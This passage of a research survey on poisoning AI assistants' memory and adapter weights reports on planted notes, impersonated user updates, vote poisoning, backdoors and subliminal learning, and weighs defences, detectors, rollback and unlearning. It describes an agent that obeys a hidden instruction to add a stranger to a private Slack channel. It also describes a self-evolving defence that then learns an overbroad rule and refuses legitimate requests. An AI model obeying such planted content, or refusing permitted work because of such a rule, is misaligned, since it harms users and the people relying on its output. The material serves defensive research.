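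In Rehberger's test, Gemini treated a user's "yes" to one thing as permission for another. A confirmation button controlled by the software would be safer than a reply in the chat, provided it appears beside the exact wording of the note. Even then, the user can judge only the words on the screen. Someone who approved Babo's note about looking up an email, for example, would not have seen what the email contained.

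Frequent questions would also take up time the assistant is meant to save. Most of the agents Torres and colleagues tested store something from every interaction, and a user who faces dozens of questions a day will probably stop reading them. Some notes are also saved when the user may have left, such as a summary at the end of a session or those from ChatGPT's background curation. A developer could have the assistant ask only about notes that might redirect an order, a payment or a message. Maria might still approve "prefers Aldermoor" if she had just read the company's page and liked it. She would have a better reason to refuse if the question also showed that the claim came from Aldermoor's website.

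### Whether the system records the source

The source also matters because people change their minds. If Maria really switches to Aldermoor, her assistant should update its notes. A system that refuses every change to a stored fact would block many attacks, but its notes would soon be out of date.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, tested both problems together. They studied the memory manager, a model that decides what to store and which records to pass to a second model that answers. When a person reports a change in their own circumstances, the manager should save the new fact and mark the old one as valid only until then. When a web page, tool result or pasted text contains an attack, the manager should save only the harmless part, or nothing.

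To score the managers, the researchers used a measure called evidence-conditioned accuracy:

$$\text{ECA}=\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\times\mathbf{1}[C\subseteq S]$$

$C$ is the set of records the answer needs, all of them up to date and free of attacks, and $S$ is the set the manager selected. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer based on the wrong records scores 0.

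The researchers trained a manager based on Qwen3-4B on 400 synthetic episodes. They built most of these by inserting changes and attacks into a single conversation. The table compares its ECA with that of the untrained model and three existing systems that used the same model.

| Memory manager | Ordinary questions | Questions after a genuine change | Questions after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
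| Untrained | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| A-Mem | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| A-MemGuard | 33.3% | 11.2% or less | 21.3% |
| Trained | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% |

A-MemGuard, a defence against planted memories, drops retrieved records whose implied reasoning looks unsafe or disagrees with the rest. It helped against attacks but also removed valid records, which lowered the score on ordinary questions. A-Mem never deletes a note, and it passed planted records to the answering model in every attacked case. The trained manager passed them on in 59.6% of cases, compared with 92.2% before training. It took 0.39 seconds per turn, which was faster than Mem0 or A-MemGuard.

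The ranking changes if only the answers count. A-Mem answered 66% of the attacked questions correctly, apparently because the answering model often ignored the planted passages. The trained manager got only about 43% right, calculated from the paper's reported averages. A user who wants one correct answer might prefer A-Mem, but the planted record stays in its store and may mislead a weaker model later. This test used only 47 attacked questions, all about general knowledge, so it gives little information about notes like Maria's.

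A second test, by Zhao and colleagues, comes closer to her case. It used 78 changes in people's lives, such as a move to another city. In one version, the person reported the change. In the other, the same claim arrived in a tool result or someone else's message, worded as if the person had written it.

| Memory manager | Used the new fact after a genuine report | Selected the false record after an impersonation |
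|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.5% | 60.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 50.0% | 82.1% |
| Trained | 70.5% | 75.6% |

Training made the manager much more willing to accept genuine changes, but impersonators also fooled it more often. The records carry source labels, but these were not enough to prevent the mistake. A fixed rule in the software might use the labels more reliably, for example by accepting changes to facts about Maria only from Maria's own account. That rule would have blocked all 78 impersonations, but it would also reject a truthful email from a colleague about her new office.

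The rule works only if the software labels text by how it arrived and ignores any name in the text itself. Requests from the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found would still get through, because they arrive as the user's own messages. A more detailed label could record that a link had filled in the request. Summaries and distilled rules also need the labels of everything that went into them, because the agent appears as their author.

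Training two other small models in the same way as the manager also lowered their scores on a benchmark in which later facts replace earlier ones without anyone reporting a change. One model's score fell from 66.0% to 28.0% and the other's from 47.3% to 18.0%. A manager that has learned to look for reported changes may miss a change that nobody reports.

### Whether notes may contain instructions

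The memory planted in Rehberger's SpAIware attack was an instruction to leak the user's messages. A store limited to facts would have excluded it. But users also want assistants to remember instructions, such as "always compare three suppliers". A developer could keep these on a settings page that only the user can edit, and treat everything in the ordinary memory store as information rather than instructions.

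The line between facts and instructions is hard to hold, as a defence by Torres and colleagues shows. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a language model gives each proposed note four scores from 0 to 1. They cover how clearly the note comes from a known source ($o$), how far to trust it ($r$), how much it resembles an instruction ($t$) and how useful it seems ($u$). The software then calculates usefulness and vulnerability:

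$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

It saves the note only if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. A statement by the user has an origin score of 1.0, while an email from an untrusted sender has 0.2. For three invented notes based on such an email, the vulnerability check gives these results:

| Proposed note | Type score | Vulnerability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order from Aldermoor | 1.0 (instruction) | 0.80 | Rejected |
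| The user prefers Aldermoor | 0.5 (preference) | 0.40 | Passes |
| A supplier's email address has changed | 0.1 (contact information) | 0.08 | Passes |

The first two notes would have much the same effect on Maria's orders, but only the one worded as an instruction fails this check. The third would pass it from any source, because its vulnerability can never exceed 0.1. It would also pass the usefulness check if the model rated it essential, since $U$ would be at least 0.6 even with no trust. Yet a false change of address is one of the researchers' examples of a GhostWriter attack.

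These formulas may help explain why the middle level still saved 70–84% of the planted notes when the agents and the defence used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level replaces the formulas with seven questions, including whether the note could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other notes. A second model then looks for signs that an attacker manipulated the first. At this level, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini saved an average of 15% of the planted notes, while Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the strict format, saved 77%. When the researchers also screened notes at retrieval, the full attack succeeded in 20% of cases with Llama and, on average, in fewer than 12% with the other three models.

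Torres and colleagues measured usefulness by giving the agents questions and tasks from a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. With A-Mem, turning on the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the score for how well answers matched the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04, except when the model was DeepSeek, where the score stayed level. The loss is small, but the researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

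They also found that ordinary prompt-injection filters give only partial protection. One filter, DataFilter, caught none of their attack emails. Another, PromptArmor, uses a general model to check whether a text contains an injected instruction. With ChatGPT as that model, it caught 85% of emails that contained orders but only 6% of those that contained false facts or polite requests. Planted facts are hard for such filters to catch because they may contain no suspicious wording. Rejecting "the user prefers Aldermoor" would require information about whether the claim is true or who made it, which the sentence doesn't contain.

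Systems such as Mem0 may update their memory in a separate process after the conversation, so a filter that protects only the live reply doesn't control what this process saves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* adds that a summarizing model may treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker could then get a false claim into the summary by repeating it in several wordings, without issuing a command.

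These filters are still somewhat useful against planted text that does ask the assistant to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues tested models that scan documents for such text and remove it before the assistant reads them. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text.

### How many people one write can affect

Separate memory stores stop attacks like MINJA from reaching other users, but they don't protect Maria from a note in her own account, and they prevent colleagues from benefiting from each other's records. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* leaves shared stores out of its threat model, and none of the studies discussed here measures how much security a company gains, or how much useful experience it loses, by keeping users' memories separate. A company could also save every record privately at first and copy it to the shared store only after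 a second person has checked it.

The same choice exists for weights. A separate adapter for each session or user limits how far a planted change can spread, while a shared model lets each user benefit from what the others teach it.

Where many people contribute to the same rules or weights, the operator can limit each account's contribution. In OEP, the attacker's share of the records mattered most, while Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. For a model that learns from votes, a limit on the number of training examples per account would therefore work better than a limit on each account's share. If each account could supply at most five examples, an attacker would need 20 accounts to cast the 100 votes that noticeably changed the model's answers about false financial news. This limit would make the attack harder, but someone who can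 easily create accounts could still carry it out.

### The last check before training

A source label can stay with a note for as long as the note exists, but it doesn't normally survive training. Suppose that the assistant learns from one of Maria's messages and from Aldermoor's page in a single training step:

$$\Delta\phi=\eta\,(g_{\text{Maria}}+g_{\text{page}})$$

If the gradients are (1, 2) for the message and (3, 1) for the page, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.02, the weights change by (0.08, 0.06). Many other pairs of texts would produce the same change, so nobody can tell from the weights alone which text contributed what. The operator can keep a log of the training data, but the model doesn't use it when it answers. A model with a text memory can discount a claim labelled "from Aldermoor's website", but after training the label is no longer there. An exception would be a system that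 keeps a separate adapter for each source and can switch it off. In most other systems, the check before training is the last point at which the software can treat Maria's words and Aldermoor's differently.

Feng and colleagues tested one such check on their attack conversations. They ran each of the first eleven queries through Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and ended the session at the first query labelled unsafe. The filter flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at turn 6.56. By then, the service would have trained on five or six queries. Those updates do little lasting harm in this design because the service deletes the adapter when the session ends. If the adapter lasted longer, the operator would have to undo the updates or wait to train until the filter had checked the whole session.

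The researchers don't report how often the filter flags harmless conversations. Even a low error rate could matter. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary queries, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 10% of eleven-query sessions:

$$1-0.99^{11}\approx 0.105$$

An operator could reduce this drawback by answering the flagged query but not training on it. The user would lose very little, so a check before training can be stricter than one that blocks answers.

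A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, as another of the researchers' tests shows. They also adapted a detector that checks the weights after each update. With its original threshold, it flagged 80% of the attack sessions, but also 81% of 400 sessions built from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Although the researchers had these ordinary sessions, they report the query filter's results only for attacks.

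They also didn't test attackers who word their queries to avoid the filter. Such wording might weaken the attack, since the two milder kinds of attack in their study gained no consistent advantage from updates. However, nobody designed those milder queries to exploit updates. The filter looks for dangerous subjects. A page that falsely presents Maria as a loyal customer of Aldermoor contains nothing dangerous, so a filter of this kind would probably let the service train on it.

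Checking items one at a time can miss the danger in combining lessons that each look harmless, as EvoBreak did. It can also miss a tendency that training passes on but a reader can't find in the examples at all. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these sequences also came to like owls, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model. When both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs can move its weights towards the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

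This condition rules out transfer through a page that a person at Aldermoor wrote. It matters more for services that retrain a model on records of its own work, because the model that writes the records and the model that learns from them share a base. A corrupted agent might pass on a tendency through records that each look clean, so the operator would need to log which version of the model produced each example. The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could arrange such a transfer through ordinary use.

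### A defence that learned too broad a rule

Since attackers adapt, a developer might want a defence that learns from each attack. One such system, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), has a model judge each finished task. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, another model writes a security rule, which SED stores as text and uses in later tasks. Noor and Jiang (2026) showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that a single attack can make SED refuse legitimate requests.

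A test of SED used an agent that handles Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. A hidden instruction in outside content told the agent to add a stranger to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED's judge correctly classified this as harmful. But the rule SED then learned was often too broad and treated adding people to channels as dangerous even when the user had asked for it.

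Without this attack in its memory, SED let the agent complete all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After the attack, the agent completed 18 of 50, and at least one request failed in each of the ten runs. The attack did not affect unrelated tasks, and SED still blocked all 60 repetitions of the original kind of attack. A test that measured only security would therefore have missed the damage. In Maria's office, a similar rule might block supplier changes that come from a web page, but also stop her from choosing a new supplier herself.

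The effect persisted. The success rate recovered to about 60–65% as the system processed harmless tasks, but SED never deleted the rule in these tests. More direct attacks failed. For example, Noor and Jiang put false reports of harmful actions into tool results in ten tests, and the judge never accepted them.

They then tried two ways to keep new rules narrow. The first gives the model that writes the rule a similar but legitimate request for comparison. The second generates eight legitimate requests, tests whether the finished rule would block them, and checks that the rule makes an exception for things the user has asked for. If the rule is too broad, the system rewrites it up to twice. The table shows how many legitimate requests the agent completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it includes only the tasks that the model completed reliably without the attack.

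| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100% | 100% |
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example for comparison | 82% | 72% |
| With the check on finished rules | 88% | 60% |

The 52% comes from a second set of runs. In the first set, the same model completed 18 of 50 requests (36%), so the size of the effect varies. Both methods helped without weakening protection against the original attack, but neither was clearly better. The check has the practical advantage that nobody has to supply the legitimate example by hand.

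The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had no harmful action to learn from. SED could also produce restrictive rules without an attacker, because its judge sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

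The problem can also remain after SED narrows the rule. In some of the failed tasks, the rule already had the correct exception for user requests, but the agent still refused because the request looked too much like the attack.

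## Finding and removing planted content

Checks before saving or training will miss some planted claims, so an operator also needs a way to remove them afterwards. In a text store, this mostly means finding the entries and deleting them. Weights have no separate entries to delete, so the operator has to restore an earlier copy of the model, retrain it, or try to train the effect away.

Suppose Maria's assistant read Aldermoor's page on day 3 and saved the false preference. On day 40, she notices that it has ordered envelopes from Aldermoor without comparing prices.

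### Tracing a note through a text store

The assessor first copies the whole store, because deleting notes too early could destroy evidence needed later. The assessor then starts the search from the bad order. If the system logs what it retrieves, the log lists the notes that were in the context at the time of the order. Without a log, the assessor can search the store for "Aldermoor", but a word search would miss a note like Babo's, which only told ChatGPT to look up an email.

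If the context held several notes, the assessor can repeat the request with each one removed in turn:

$$\text{effect}(m)=P(\text{bad order}\mid C)-P(\text{bad order}\mid C\setminus m)$$

$C$ is the set of notes in the context, and $C\setminus m$ is the same set without note $m$. If 7 of 10 repeated requests lead to a bad order with all the notes present, and 1 of 10 without the preference note, that note's effect is about 0.6. *MemAudit* (2026) automates this kind of search. After harm occurs, it ranks stored memories by their estimated causal effect and by how unusual they look within the structure of the store. It requires no advance knowledge of which memories are planted. Removing the memories it flagged substantially reduced the success of MINJA against a question-answering agent and the shopping agent RAP.

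Removing one note at a time can miss planted notes that have duplicates. If two notes state the same preference for Aldermoor, the assistant still orders from Aldermoor after either one is removed, so each seems harmless. The assessor therefore has to remove similar notes together.

An operator that kept the pages and files the assistant read can search those too. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to distinguish inputs containing their attack from inputs without it. The best scored 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers transferred from one model to another scored 0.74 to 0.85. Using these classifiers requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of most commercial assistants don't have.

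The next step is to list every session since day 3 that loaded the note. If the system puts all its notes into every session, that means all of them. Otherwise the assessor needs the retrieval log again, since a list of stored notes doesn't normally say when the assistant used them. The assessor then checks what the assistant wrote and did in each of those sessions. In Maria's case, the result might look like this:

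| Day | What the assessor finds | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A note that the user prefers Aldermoor | Delete it |
| 12 | A record of a paper order from Aldermoor | Keep it, since the order was real, but stop the assistant from using it as an example |
| 12 | A session summary with Maria's new office address and the false preference | Remove only the preference |
| 26 | A rule to always choose Aldermoor for office supplies | Delete it |
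| 40 | The envelope order | Cancel it if there is still time |

Maria loses one note, one rule and part of a summary, and keeps everything else the assistant has learned since day 3. Deleting only the first note would have left the rule and that part of the summary in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns about leftover traces of this kind. If the planted note had replaced a genuine one, such as "compare three suppliers", the assessor would also have had to restore the genuine note.

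Finally, the assessor opens a new session and asks for envelopes several times, then asks about things the assistant should still know. In the July *MemPoison* benchmark, when the researchers deleted the planted item from the store and ran retrieval again, more than 90% of the corrupted answers became correct at each of the three difficulty levels. But they knew exactly which item they had planted, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to what an assessor should expect.

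The assistant may also read the page again, if it is still online, and save the same note. The survey describes a benchmark, Bemula, that tests for this relearning after a user asks an agent to forget something. Bemula also tests whether unrelated memories survive and whether anyone can still extract the deleted one.

### When the agent cleans its own memory

Few people would go through these steps by hand, and many would instead ask the assistant to clean up its memory. *Hidden in Memory* didn't test that approach. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve earlier evaluations, including *Hidden in Memory*, and found that none had fully tested whether a system could remove planted content while keeping the genuine memories.

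The researchers ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Once an agent had saved the planted content, they gave it a general clean-up request that didn't name the bad entry. They judged the result by checking the memory store afterwards and ignored the agent's report of what it had deleted.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept every required genuine memory in 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, then, the agent removed the planted content but also lost something it should have kept. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much depended on the software around the model:

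| Memory system | Successful repair in OpenClaw | Successful repair in Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM was the best of the four in OpenClaw and the worst in Hermes, so an assessor would learn very little from a result for A-MEM alone. The study doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers ran each case once per combination, and a language model did most of the judging. The model agreed with two human annotators on about 91% and 92% of 500 labels.

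Maria could name the false preference, which made her situation easier than the test. But clean-up in the test started from the store as it was just after planting, before any later task had produced a summary or a rule from the planted content, so an agent would have more to find after 37 days of use.

Source labels can make the search easier. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory systems, comes with a recovery tool that deletes notes from untrusted sources. It sets aside notes from trusted sources that look like instructions, so that a person can review them. The operator can preview each action first and can reverse the deletions. Its developers also built a small benchmark, PurgeBench, which puts 30 planted entries of five kinds into a store and scores the clean-up:

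$$RC=\frac{2\,ER\cdot UR}{ER+UR}\times RR$$

$ER$ measures how much of the planted content is gone, $UR$ measures how much useful memory remains, and $RR$ measures how resistant the store is to the planted content coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero.

Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, and removed four of the five kinds of planted content. The fifth kind was an instruction inside an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source, like the summary that combined Maria's address with the false preference. No automatic procedure could remove these instructions without destroying genuine information. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. These are the developers' own results on a very small test, and they depend on the source labels being correct.

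Letting planted notes fade through ordinary forgetting did little against the attack in the May *MemPoison* paper. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a more selective method called DREAM, which probes stored memories weakly to expose suspicious ones, lets those decay step by step and reinforces the others.

### What deletion leaves behind

All these methods depend on someone suspecting a problem. No published study appears to have measured how many users review their memories or whether they would recognise a planted note. Probably few people read the list, and "prefers Aldermoor" would look ordinary among a hundred genuine preferences. Maria noticed a strange order, but she might have missed a slightly worse price for years.

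Deletion also can't undo what has happened outside the store. Maria may be able to cancel the envelopes, but she can't get back messages that the assistant sent to an attacker because of a planted instruction. The list of affected sessions shows which orders to check and whom to warn.

Deleting a note also doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Suppose Maria's assistant also has its own adapter, updated every evening from the day's work. The assessor clears the context, disconnects the text memory and asks for envelopes, and the assistant still goes straight to Aldermoor.

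### Finding the change in the weights

If the operator saved a copy of the adapter every evening, the assessor can find the day the behaviour changed by putting the same request to the saved copies. The copy from day 2 compares suppliers and the copy from day 40 doesn't. Testing the copy halfway between them halves the range, and repeating this finds the day in at most six tests. Each test needs many repeated requests because the answers vary. This works only if the change lasted. If the preference came and went, the assessor would have to test every copy.

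The search leads to day 3, when the adapter trained on Aldermoor's page and several of Maria's messages. The assessor can use gradients to choose which input to examine first. Suppose the gradient is (4, 2) for the bad order, (3, 1) for the page and (1, 2) for one of Maria's messages. The page's overlap with the bad order is 14 and the message's is 8, so the assessor starts with the page. *Delta-Influence* (2024) takes a similar approach to poisoned image data, using influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a particular output. The assessor can confirm the suspicion by training the day-2 copy on day 3's inputs in two separate runs, one with the page and one without it.

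This search starts from a known symptom, and an operator would also like to notice harmful updates before anyone complains. Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector for this that compares the weights before and after an update. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful requests, each with the beginning of an answer that complies. For each pair, the detector measures how much the perplexity of that answer has dropped:

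$$D_i=\text{PPL}_{\text{before}}(t_i\mid q_i)-\text{PPL}_{\text{after}}(t_i\mid q_i),\qquad d=\frac{\bar D}{s_D}$$

Here $q_i$ is the request and $t_i$ is the start of the answer. A positive $D_i$ means the update made compliance more likely. The score $d$ is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, and the detector flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set for each model.

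They tested it on four models with an attack in which the user supplies five harmful requests with compliant openings, and the model takes five training steps on them. On cases they hadn't used to set the thresholds, the detector caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. The attack suited the detector, since both used compliant openings to harmful requests. They didn't report the detector's results on their other two kinds of attack, and they warn that an attacker who knew or guessed the private list could probably evade it.

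Feng and colleagues then tried the detector on their conversation attack against Qwen3-8B. With the published threshold of 0.77, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold to 0.736 didn't help.

The explanation lies in the average. The conversation attack mainly raises compliance with the one request it is aimed at, and that request was apparently one of the 100 on the list. In an extreme case, the perplexity of one answer drops by an amount $a$ and the other 99 don't change. The average drop is then $a/100$ and the standard deviation is $a/10$, which gives:

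$$d=\frac{a/100}{a/10}=0.1$$

The score is 0.1 however large $a$ is, far below the threshold. In the real sessions, the other answers also changed somewhat and the average dropped, but the drop was too small relative to the variation between answers.

Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that scores every update separately and takes the highest score in each session. It flagged attacks and ordinary conversations about equally often. When they recalibrated it to allow up to 10% false alarms, it caught 6 of 50 new attack sessions and flagged 6 of 200 ordinary ones. The detector may still be useful against updates that weaken refusals generally. It would miss a planted preference for one envelope supplier, even if the provider replaced the harmful requests with a hundred everyday tasks, because only one or two of those tasks would involve envelopes.

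### Restoring an earlier copy

Once the assessor knows that the page changed the adapter, the operator can choose between several remedies:

| Remedy | What the operator needs | What Maria loses | Whether the page's effect is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the adapter | The original model | All 40 days of learning | Yes |
| Roll back to day 2 | A saved copy from day 2 | 38 days of learning | Yes |
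| Roll back and replay clean inputs | The copy and a log of inputs | Little, if the log is complete | Yes, if the replay leaves out everything derived from the page |
| Approximate unlearning | The bad inputs, and usually clean ones too | Hard to predict | Uncertain |

Discarding is the simplest remedy, and it costs little when an adapter lasts only for a session, as in Feng and colleagues' service.

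Rollback is better for an adapter kept per user, but only if a clean copy still exists. If the operator kept copies for 30 days, the oldest copy would be from day 10 when Maria complained on day 40, and every copy would contain the change. The operator therefore has to keep copies for longer than planted content is likely to go unnoticed. Adapters are small, so this should be affordable.

Replay starts from the day-2 copy and repeats the training of days 3 to 40 without the page. Leaving out only the page may not be enough. If the adapter learned from rewarded actions, the log also contains the paper order from day 12 and perhaps Maria's thanks when the paper arrived, and training on those would teach the assistant the preference again. The operator has to find the records derived from the page first, as in the text store, and should clean that store before the replay so that the false note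 doesn't produce more of them.

Subtracting the page's contribution from the current weights doesn't fully undo its effect. With a step size of 0.02 and a gradient of (3, 1), the page changed the weights by (0.06, 0.02). Every later update built on this change, and some would have been different without it. In this sense, Lin and colleagues are right that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. Restoring a saved copy returns the whole adapter to its exact earlier state, but it also removes every update made since the copy was saved.

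Waiting for planted content to fade is no more reliable here than in a text store. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) treat persistence as a standard measure of an attack, including whether it survives further training on clean data. Maria's later messages might weaken the preference, as later facts weakened earlier ones in O'Neill and colleagues' work, but the assessor would have to test for that.

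### Retraining without the bad data

When no clean copy exists, the surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the bad data, which is very expensive for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a method called SISA to reduce the cost. It divides the training data into separate *shards* and trains one model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving the model before each slice. The models never exchange updates, and the system combines their answers when someone uses it.

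To delete a training example, the operator finds the shard and slice that contain it, restores the copy saved before that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there. With ten shards of five slices each, removing an example in the fourth slice means repeating the last two stages of training for one model out of ten. Maria's adapter, with its daily copies, works much like a single shard with one slice per day.

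*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) adds that SISA can save more work if the operator knows which data it will probably have to delete. An assistant's operator could train on the user's own words first and outside pages last, or give outside pages their own shard. The disadvantage of SISA is that each model learns from only part of the data. Training ten small adapters takes much less compute than training ten large models, so SISA seems better suited to adapters, though these two papers didn't test it on them.

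Retraining works only if the operator finds the bad data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any unidentified poison left in the training set puts the trigger back into the new model. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with a voting attack, 100 votes were enough to change the model's choice of headlines. If an attacker cast 200 votes and the operator found half of them, the remaining 100 could have the same effect.

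### Approximate unlearning

*Approximate unlearning* is meant to achieve the effect of retraining with much less computation, usually through some extra training on the existing model. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also removes the effects of poisoned training data. They gave eight methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews.

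No method matched retraining against every kind of attack. In one test, poison had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved, but this method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Another method, gradient ascent, reverses the training steps for the bad examples. In the accuracy test, it left the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

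A standard check could have missed these failures. It tests whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them, and most methods did well on it. A more sensitive test, which used specially marked examples, showed that those examples still influenced the model. An assessor should therefore test for the planted behaviour itself.

The researchers suggest two reasons, which they checked on simple linear models. Poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small amount of further training can't move them back. It also moves them in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, because the overlap between the poison and clean gradients is close to zero.

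These models were small, and the methods have since developed. But *MUBox* (2025) found that, for image classifiers, success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Position* (June 2026) argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely. It relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' results and calls poisoning a particularly informative test.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026) reports a more encouraging result for language-model agents with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Its method doesn't require the operator to know the trigger. The operator first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger and a harmless response. This often displaces the unknown backdoor. The operator then trains the known one away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second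 removed almost all of the rest.

Removal was less complete when the model had several backdoors. With up to four installed together, the first step erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone. Maria's false preference has no trigger, so these results may not apply to it. For her adapter, rollback and replay remain the better choice as long as the copies and logs exist.

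### When many people share the model

Rolling Maria's adapter back to day 2 affects only her. If the page had changed a model that everyone used, the same rollback would erase 38 days of learning for every user. An operator would be unlikely to do that over one office's envelopes, but might do it to remove a planted habit of writing insecure code. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, the model could go through about 180 versions in 38 days, and any of them might have passed the behaviour on.

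Replay would be harder too. The operator would need logs from every user, including people who have since deleted their data or never agreed to long storage. If the model learns from its own actions, corrupted versions of it would have produced many of the later records. Those records could pass on the behaviour even if they looked clean, as in the experiment on subliminal learning, so the safest replay would leave out everything those versions wrote.

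Tracing the consequences of a planted entry is also a problem in a shared text store. Deleting the entry takes effect for everyone at once, but the assessor has to check the sessions of every user who might have loaded it, and each of those users may have orders to cancel or colleagues to warn.

Deletion can also be part of an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds several examples to a training set that are designed to have very little effect together. The attacker then asks the operator to delete some of them, and the rest begin to do harm. This requires a service that retrains when a contributor asks for deletion. Such a service should repeat its safety tests after removing data, as it does after adding it.

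If each company or group of users had its own adapter, the operator would have to roll back and replay only the one that Aldermoor's page had reached.
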